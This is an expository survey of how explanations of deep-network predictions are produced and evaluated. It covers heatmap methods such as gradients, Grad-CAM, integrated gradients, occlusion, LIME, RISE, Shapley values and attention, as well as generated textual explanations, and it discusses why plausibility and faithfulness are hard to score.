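# Textual and visual explanations of deep model decisions, and why they are hard to score

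## What an explanation of a single prediction is

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters set by automatic training on examples. An engineer can read all of these parameters and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. One response is to provide a reason with the answer, in the form of a sentence, a highlighted part of the input, or both. Researchers have proposed many ways to score these reasons but have not agreed on one.

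### One output for one input

A classifier is a network with a fixed list of possible labels, or classes. For each input it computes one number per class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write $S_c(I)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $I$. Their network had 1,000 classes, so every photograph produced 1,000 scores. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

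$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

If the only classes are "surfing", "sailing" and "swimming", with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the softmax converts the scores to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model predicts "surfing".

An explanation can address either the raw score of a class or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score, because the probability of a class can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. In the example, lowering the score for "sailing" from 2 to 0 raises the probability of "surfing" to 0.84, although the score for "surfing" stays the same.

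An explanation of a single prediction covers one output for one input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used a photograph that a Google image classifier had scored 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". They explained each output separately by showing only the patches of the picture that counted towards that label. The guitar was acoustic, and the patches for "electric guitar" made the mistake understandable because they showed that the network had picked up on the fretboard.

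Explanations of a single prediction are usually called *local*, to distinguish them from *global* explanations of the whole model. Simonyan and colleagues also produced global explanations, by generating artificial images that maximize the score of a class. Such an image gives an idea of what the network has learned about the class in general, not about any particular photograph. A local explanation can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the model because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that decides one case may hardly matter overall.

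Many systems that give reasons for their answers do *visual question answering* (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task in *VQA*, along with a dataset of roughly 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Different questions about the same image concern different parts of it, sometimes the background, so a reason has to fit the question as well as the image. Most answers are short, which lets a system treat the task as classification. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used the 3,000 most frequent answers as classes. Current multimodal language models instead generate answers piece by piece, but each piece still comes from scores over a fixed vocabulary.

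### Heatmaps, sentences, numbers and selections

A *visual explanation* is a heatmap or mask that marks the parts of an input said to matter for a prediction. For example, when the system of Park and colleagues is asked whether a pictured meal is healthy, it answers "no" and marks the hot dog. Older papers sometimes use the term differently. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) used it for generated sentences about the visible features of birds, and produced no heatmaps.

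A *textual explanation*, also called a natural-language explanation, is one or more sentences giving reasons for a prediction. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, gives an example from a task about pairs of sentences. In one sentence a dog runs on a track, and in the other it runs around its yard. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither sentence contains that fact, so highlighting words in them could not convey it.

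An *attribution* assigns each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its importance to one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines this formally. Let $F$ be the function that the network computes, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ the input, and $x'$ a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image. An attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to the baseline. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. Sneezing and headache contribute to the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For an image, the attribution can be shown as a heatmap over the pixels.

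A *rationale* is a subset of the input, such as some words or image regions, offered as evidence for a prediction. If a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous", those two words are a rationale for the label "negative", even though other parts of the review, such as the reviewer declining to waste any more words on the film, also support that label. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that select such snippets, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) likewise hold that a rationale should be enough for the prediction but may leave out other evidence. An attribution instead gives every feature a number, and keeping only the features with the highest numbers turns it into a rationale.

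Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer "highlight" to "rationale", because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind the selection that the model may not have. The objection is fair, and it applies to much of the vocabulary in this field. "Rationale" is still the common word, and it is harmless as long as it refers only to the selected words.

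### How the network decided, or why the answer is right

Wiegreffe and Marasović describe explanations as answers to the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?" This question can be about either what happened inside the network or what makes the label correct.

Park and colleagues distinguish *introspective* explanations, which are meant to reflect the network's inner workings and decision process, from *justifications*, which are meant to communicate which visual evidence supports the answer, whether or not the network used it. Hendricks and colleagues made the same distinction two years earlier, using a photograph of a western grebe, a water bird. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspective, since a filter is one of the network's internal pattern detectors. "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" is a justification, which a birdwatcher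 could write without knowing about the network.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their system produces justifications. They compare its output to what one person says when asked to explain another's actions, and they concede that it would not necessarily help an engineer debug a network. They argue that explaining why someone would call a picture a calico cat is a worthwhile AI problem in itself. That seems right, but a system trained to justify answers will also justify wrong ones. When asked whether a man looked happy, their system answered "yes", where the reference answer was "no", and gave the justification that he had a smile on his face.

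How much this matters depends on the use. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, list three things that explanations could do for a self-driving car: help people accept it, let them anticipate what it will do, and let car and user communicate. In their view, justifications (which they call "rationalizations") can help with acceptance but are less useful for the other two, which require knowing what in the scene actually caused the car to brake. To train and test their system, they paid people to watch driving videos and explain the driver's actions as a driving instructor would. This gave them observers' accounts of human drivers. They had no record of the neural controller's true reasons to compare with, because nobody can write those down, a difficulty that affects the whole subject.

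### Plausibility and faithfulness

Introspection and justification are aims of an explanation. The standard terms for how good an explanation is are *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people, and *faithfulness*, how accurately it represents what the model did with the input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two apart in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though they did not invent either term. Recent work, such as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still defines them in much the same way.

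Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and is attached to a finished model. Its explanations will tend to sound right because of that training, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because the judge would have distrusted a clumsy one.

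Asking people is therefore no way to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. People can report whether a reason convinces them, but that measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates a much more complicated process and must lose something, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two diverge. They call for degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps for a particular task or region of inputs.

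A faithful explanation can still mislead its reader. In some systems, one component selects a rationale and another predicts from the selected words alone, so it is clear which words reached the second component. In their paper on highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg showed that the first component may still convey the answer through the positions of the words it selects. It could, for example, mark the start of the text for one label and the end for the other. To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlights. On a set of film reviews, it recovered one such system's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that nothing in the design prevents the system from relying on these positions, although, as they note, it does not prove that the system does so.

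### Surfing, from the water alone

Suppose a model uses only the blue water in a photograph of a person on a surfboard to answer "surfing", but the accompanying explanation is "because the person is standing on a board."

Vision models can rely on the background rather than the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to do this, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it labeled animals by the snow. More recent cases were not deliberate. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) reports tests of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on videos that show a person performing one action against the background of another. Given a single frame and a list of 400 actions, CLIP chose the person's action 4.32% of the time and the action that matched the background 15.07% of the time.

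The sentence about the board works as a justification, because the person is on a board and that is a good reason to call the activity surfing, arguably a better one than the water. It is false as an introspective explanation. Although highly plausible, it is unfaithful, because this model would still answer "surfing" if the board were erased from the picture. The sentence "because much of the picture is blue" would be faithful, but few people would accept it as a reason, since pictures of swimmers and sailing boats also show blue water.

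Whether the sentence about the board is a bad explanation depends on what it claims, and the wording doesn't settle that, since "because" can introduce either a cause or a justification. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, which requires a definite claim, and that the common forms of explanation do not specify one. If the designers offer the sentence as introspection, it is wrong. If they offer it as a justification, its unfaithfulness is not a defect, though a user who reads it as an account of the network will form a false belief.

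A small change to the photograph makes the justification wrong on either reading. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for textual explanations of answers about images, mentions that a stock sentence about a person riding a surfboard may accompany a picture of a surfing dog. The answer is still correct, but the justification now misdescribes the image.

### Two good reasons for one answer

The surfing case applies two standards to one explanation. It is just as common for one answer to have two explanations, as in an example from Kayser and colleagues. The question is "Is the girl happy?" and the answer is "Yes". One explanation is that she has a big smile on her face. Another is that her team has just scored a goal. Both are correct, but the smile is a sign of her happiness while the goal is its cause, and neither fact implies the other. A heatmap could easily mark the smile, but the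 goal takes some inference from the scene. Neither explanation shows which fact the model used, if it used either.

Several explanations of one prediction can be valid, and each metric rewards a different property: likeness to what a person wrote, power to convince, or agreement with what the model did. An explanation may do well on one metric and badly on another without any error in the measurement. Even faithfulness, the last of these properties, has no single score, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the existing tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Scoring is harder still for less literal tasks. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which studies images designed to persuade, observes that the same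 image and message can admit several plausible lines of reasoning, with no fixed sequence of steps to check against. DeYoung and colleagues responded to the difficulty of scoring explanations by publishing several metrics without favoring any, since they held that the quality of a rationale depends on what someone wants it for.

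## How visual explanations are produced

A heatmap depends on the method that produced it as well as on the model. Two methods applied to the same prediction often give different maps. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of these differences to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as a missing pixel, which reference image to compare with, and how to alter the image when testing the model.

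### Gradients

The gradient of a class score gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. Training a network already requires gradients, so standard software computes them efficiently by working backwards from the output through the layers. Simonyan and colleagues were among the first to turn class-score gradients into heatmaps.

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

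$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The heatmap shows the absolute value of each pixel's entry in $w$. A color pixel has three entries (red, green and blue), and the map uses the largest absolute value. The computation takes one backward pass through the network.

A pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the score a lot, in either direction. Brightness therefore measures the score's sensitivity to a pixel, not the pixel's contribution to the score. If the surfboard is bright in the map for "surfing", altering the board slightly might raise or lower the score. The map also depends on how the gradients are processed. Some users keep the gradient's sign, and some multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, because a pixel's contribution in a linear model is its weight times its value. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged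 the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of each picture.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, objected that fine-grained gradient maps barely distinguish one class from another. They showed this with a photograph of a cat and a dog and a sharpened form of gradient map called guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients through active units. The maps for the two animals looked nearly identical. (Guided backpropagation also did badly later, when researchers checked whether such maps change once a network's parameters are randomized.)

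Their alternative works on an inner layer of a convolutional network. Such a network contains many filters, each of which scans the picture for one pattern and produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers showing where the pattern occurred. Grad-CAM usually takes the last layer of this kind, where the patterns come closest to parts of objects and the grid still preserves their positions. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ the number of cells in it, and $y^c$ the raw score of class $c$. The method averages the gradients over each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part:

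$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a layer has only two feature maps, each with four cells. The first responds to waves and the second to sails, and the class is "surfing":

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

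If the four gradients for the first map are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, their average is 0.5. If those for the second are −1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1, their average is −1. The weighted sum and its positive part are then

$$0.5A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1.5 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^{\text{surfing}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap marks the bottom of the picture, most strongly on the left. It shows where the layer found patterns that, on average, raise the score for "surfing". Averaging the gradients can hide patterns that affect the score. If the gradients for the first map were 2, −2, 1 and −1, its weight would be zero and the waves would disappear from the explanation, even though the score depends on them in every cell.

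The map depends on the answer being explained. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model for the color of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" covered the lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. The method also helped them find a fault in a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, which was using faces and hairstyles. In its training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training pictures by gender, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

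A Grad-CAM map shows little about how strongly the model favors a class, however. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, almost none. The map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a map can look convincing for a class to which the model gives almost no probability.

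The main choice is which layer to use. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the last layer has a 14-by-14 grid, which is too coarse for thin objects such as bicycles, but earlier layers located objects less well. Removing the final ReLU raised the error in locating objects from about 60% to 75%, because the maps then also marked evidence for other classes. This error measures only how well a map locates the object, so it doesn't show which map better describes the model.

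### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the model only very close to the image, where the score may already have leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the only input no importance.

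Their remedy is to start from a baseline image $x'$, such as an all-black one, move in a straight line to the actual image $x$, and accumulate the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplied by the distance of 2, it gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds in general, a property called *completeness*:

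$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated gradients divide the change in score from the baseline to the image among the image's pixels. Individual attributions can be negative. For a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the inputs depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives one half. From a baseline of (1, 0), only the second input changes along the path, so it receives everything. Both divisions are correct for their baselines. In an image, a pixel that equals its baseline always receives zero attribution. With a black baseline, a surfer's black wetsuit therefore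 gets none, however much the model relies on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no recognizable content. A black image and random noise both qualify, but they produce different maps. The user also chooses how many points on the path to sample. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in score.

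They also argued that only their method meets a short list of reasonable requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original argument, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied four corrected versions. Those results make the method a principled choice within a certain class of methods, but they do not determine which baseline to use.

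### Covering parts of the picture

Perturbation methods change the input, run the model again and record what happens to the output. They don't need access to the model's internals.

The simplest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a gray square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball stayed visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) writes the procedure as a sum over masks $M_1, \ldots, M_n$, each equal to 0 on the covered pixels and 1 elsewhere:

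$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - M_i)\left(1 - \frac{f(x \odot M_i)}{f(x)}\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If covering a region lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, every pixel in that region gains 0.75. A last step rescales the map so its values add up to one.

Occlusion shows how the model's output changes when one region of an image is covered and the rest stays visible. The size of the covering square matters because a large object may stay recognizable behind a small square, while a large square blurs the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35. Occlusion can also miss evidence when other evidence in the image is sufficient. If either the board or the wave is enough for the model to predict "surfing", covering only one of them doesn't change the output.

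LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues used for the guitar photograph, hides several regions at once. It first divides the picture into patches of similar neighboring pixels, called superpixels. It then makes many copies with random patches grayed out and runs the model on each. Finally, it fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the output from the list of visible patches, by minimizing

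$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of visible (1) and hidden (0) patches, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions, which approximate how much each patch adds to the output near this image.

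A LIME user has to choose the superpixels, the fill color, the width $\sigma$, the number of copies and the number $K$ of patches to report. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 for the guitar. They acknowledge that LIME can't explain some model behavior, such as a classifier labeling all sepia-toned pictures "retro", because no single patch carries the tone. They also expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to random sampling. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting involves several sources of uncertainty, and Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, describes LIME as known to be unstable.

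Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispensed with both the superpixels and the linear model. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) multiplies the picture by thousands of random masks, and the value of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

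RISE starts each mask as a 7-by-7 grid of random zeros and ones, then enlarges and smooths it to the size of the picture. Masking each pixel separately would need far more samples, and scattered black pixels can change a classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. In one test, a network found a cow in a picture of sheep, and the map RISE produced to explain the "cow" label marked the one black sheep.

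Occlusion measures a region's value when the rest of the picture is intact, whereas RISE measures it when about half of the rest is missing. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes explicit that RISE's value is a mean prediction, not a difference. If the average score over all masks is 0.3, a pixel that doesn't affect the model's output also gets about 0.3, so only differences within the map are informative. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps still contained background noise.

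All of these methods must fill the hidden area with something. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that an oval region on a flat background may lead a classifier to classify the image as a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edges that a flat fill creates, but a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring may remove too little information. Neither fill simply removes the information, and the two can produce different maps.

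### Shapley values

The contribution of a patch can depend on which other patches are visible. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, deals with this by averaging. Start with everything hidden, reveal the patches one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when patch $i$ appears. The average change over all orders is the attribution:

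$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ patches, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the patches in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orderings of the patches in which exactly those in $S$ come before patch $i$.

Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the change in output, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Shapley values change the inputs from the baseline one at a time and average over both orders. Whichever input changes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each is credited with one half. Integrated gradients change both inputs together along a straight path, where $x_1$ is always smaller and alone determines the output, so it receives all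 the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that if each feature is either present or absent, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions add up to the output, absent features receive nothing, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows in every context. They called their version SHAP. The proof does not specify how to represent an absent feature. When the features are image patches, a user can paint the hidden ones gray, replace them with pieces of other images, or average over likely contents given the visible patches. These options give different values when patches depend on one another, as neighboring parts of a photograph do.

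Shapley values can rarely be computed exactly. Twenty patches have about a million subsets, so users work with superpixels and a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP obtains the values from a linear fit like LIME's, but with different weights. With ten patches, a copy that shows only one patch has 70 times the weight of a copy that shows five. LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the original, and Lundberg and Lee show that LIME doesn't recover Shapley values with its usual settings.

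### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many vision models, seem to offer a shortcut. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each as a *token*, a list of numbers. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The *attention weights* in this average are positive and add up to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

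The matrices $Q$ and $K$ contain vectors of length $d_k$ that the network computes from the tokens. Many vision transformers have an extra token that gathers information for the prediction. Its row of $A$ in the last layer can serve directly as a heatmap over the patches.

By the last layer, however, each token already contains information from other patches. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, takes this into account by multiplying the layers together. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, describe it as an estimate of the flow of information from the patches to the output token. Each layer also carries its input forward unchanged, and rollout represents this by mixing the attention matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$:

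$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I), \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1$$

In an example with two layers and two patches, the output token in the second layer gives patch 1 a weight of 0.6 and patch 2 a weight of 0.4. In the first layer, patch 1 gives patch 2 a weight of 0.9, while patch 2 and the output token attend only to themselves. Rollout assigns 0.165 to patch 1, 0.335 to patch 2, and the remaining 0.5 to the output token itself. It therefore ranks patch 2 first, whereas the last layer alone ranks patch 1 first. The map also depends on which layers are included and on how the user combines each layer's heads, which are separate sets of attention weights.

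Researchers have disputed for years whether attention explains a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that attention is only one of several routes through which an input can influence the output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace made the best-known case against attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights in text models often agreed poorly with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could often produce almost the same prediction.

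Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example, whereas a model learns its attention together with all its other parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. When they tested both sets of weights in a simpler model, the original weights were more useful than the substitutes. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not refute the first.

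That reply shows that attention weights can carry real information, but not that a patch with a high weight decided the answer. Zeiler and Fergus had found a similar mismatch in a convolutional network, where the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on a car while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Rollout also doesn't use the class score, so it produces the same map for "surfing" as for "sailing" and cannot explain why the model preferred one to the other.

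### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The older families of methods are still in use. In their 2026 overview, Singh and colleagues describe gradient-based methods, such as Grad-CAM and its descendants Layer-CAM and Finer-CAM, as the most common way to make heatmaps. They warn that erratic gradients in deep networks can make these maps unstable. They also list rollout for vision transformers, and perturbation methods such as occlusion, LIME and RISE. *Explaining What Machines See*, a 2025 review of methods for object detectors, still recommends RISE because it works with any vision model.

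Grad-CAM works on a vision transformer if the user arranges the patch tokens back into a grid and treats each of their components as a feature map. In 2021, Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf showed how to make attention maps specific to a class as well, by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen score and keeping the positive products before combining the layers. Akhtar mentions that layer-wise relevance propagation has also been extended to transformers. This method passes the output score backwards and divides it among the units of each layer without changing the total.

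A vision-language model that writes its answer adds another choice, namely which output to explain. Petsiuk and colleagues had already faced it with a captioning model. They took the probability of one word, given the image and the words before it,

$$f(I, s, w_k) = P[w_k \mid I, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1}]$$

and applied RISE to that number, which gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the same caption. Selvaraju and colleagues instead explained the probability of a whole caption. The same options exist for a current model that answers "Yes, she is smiling". A map for "smiling" may differ from a map for "yes", and a word that the preceding text makes almost certain may depend very little on the picture.

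Access to the model also limits the choice of method. Methods that use gradients or attention weights require the model's internals, which companies seldom release for their strongest models. Perturbation needs only inputs and outputs, but it takes thousands of queries per picture, which is expensive. If the service does not report probabilities, the user also has to estimate them from repeated answers.

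Singh and colleagues avoid the repeated queries by training a small additional network on top of a frozen model. The network learns from a score for how well the model predicts from the highlighted part alone, and then produces a heatmap in a single pass. Training requires access to the model's internals. Akhtar notes that heatmaps from external modules like this may reflect the module instead of the model they are supposed to explain.

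## How textual explanations are produced, alone and together with pointing

Heatmap methods compute a map from an existing network. Classifiers output only scores, so to produce textual explanations, researchers attached a text-generating component and trained it on sentences written by people. The kind of explanation the system could give depended on what those sentences were about and what information the component received.

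### Explaining a bird's species

In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues set two requirements for a sentence explaining why a photograph shows a particular species of bird. It must be true of the photograph and mention what sets the species apart. "A large bird with a white neck and black back" correctly describes a western grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species may not be true of the photograph. For example, it might mention the red spot that many downy woodpeckers have on the head, even if the bird in the picture lacks one.

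The dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with five sentences per photograph. The people who wrote the sentences described the birds without trying to justify a classification. An image classifier with 84% accuracy supplied the photograph's features and the predicted species. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence one item at a time while keeping a memory of earlier items, then wrote the explanation. At each step, it assigned a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the words so far $w_{0:t}$, the image $I$ and the class $C$.

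The first part of the training objective is the *relevance loss*, averaged over $N$ training examples:

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t}, I, C)$$

(The paper omits the minus sign that the formula needs if it is to be minimized.) A word from the human sentence adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. Training therefore makes the model imitate the human descriptions, including the many that would fit several species.

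Rewarding individual distinctive words would not solve this, because it usually takes a whole sentence to single out a species. Many birds are black and some have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is a bronzed cowbird. Hendricks and colleagues therefore had the model write a complete sentence $\tilde{w}$ and passed it to a separate classifier that saw only the sentence. The reward is the probability that this classifier gives to the correct species, $R(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$. With a weight $\lambda$ for the second part, the *discriminative loss*, training minimizes

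$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\big[R(\tilde{w})\big]$$

Ordinary training cannot optimize this reward directly, because the model writes by drawing words at random from its probabilities. A small adjustment to a parameter may raise the probability of "red" from 0.30 to 0.31, yet the drawn word is either "red" or something else, so there is no gradient to follow. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning, uses the expected reward over all possible sentences, which does change smoothly:

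$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tilde{w})\big] = \sum_{\tilde{w}} R(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W\,p(\tilde{w}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w})\big]$$

The second step holds because the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. Suppose the model can write only two sentences, one that mentions the red eye, with probability $p$ and reward 0.4, and one that says only that the bird is black, with probability $1-p$ and reward 0.02. The expected reward grows by 0.38 for each unit of $p$, and the right-hand side gives the same result: $p \cdot 0.4 \cdot \frac{1}{p} - (1-p) \cdot 0.02 \cdot \frac{1}{1-p} = 0.38$. In practice, the model writes some sentences, and training makes each one more probable in proportion to its reward.

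Two experienced birdwatchers ranked the sentences of five models for 91 photographs. The full model came first, with an average rank of 2.78. A model that was given only the species, and so wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species, came second with 2.92. The model trained with the reward but not given the predicted species came last with 3.22. Random ranking would give every model an average of about 3, so the experts' preference was mild.

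The predicted species also strongly influences the text. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the model a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a colorful species, it described a red belly and a blue head that the swallow did not have.

### Checking the sentence against the picture

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to filter out such invented features. Their system draws 100 sentences from the 2016 model and splits each into phrases such as "red beak". An existing network finds the region of the photograph that best matches each phrase and scores the match. These scores are hard to compare across body parts. A belly has vaguer edges than an eye, so a correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye". Another network, the *phrase-critic*, therefore combines the phrases, regions and scores into one score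 for the sentence.

The phrase-critic learned from pairs of sentences, one by a person and one with altered details, such as "yellow beak" in place of "yellow belly". With $S^{+}$ as the score of the true sentence and $S^{-}$ as that of the altered one, the loss is

$$\max(0,\; S^{-} - S^{+} + 1)$$

It reaches zero once the true sentence leads by at least one point. To choose an explanation, the system discards sentences to which the sentence generator assigns a low probability and takes the highest-scoring one left.

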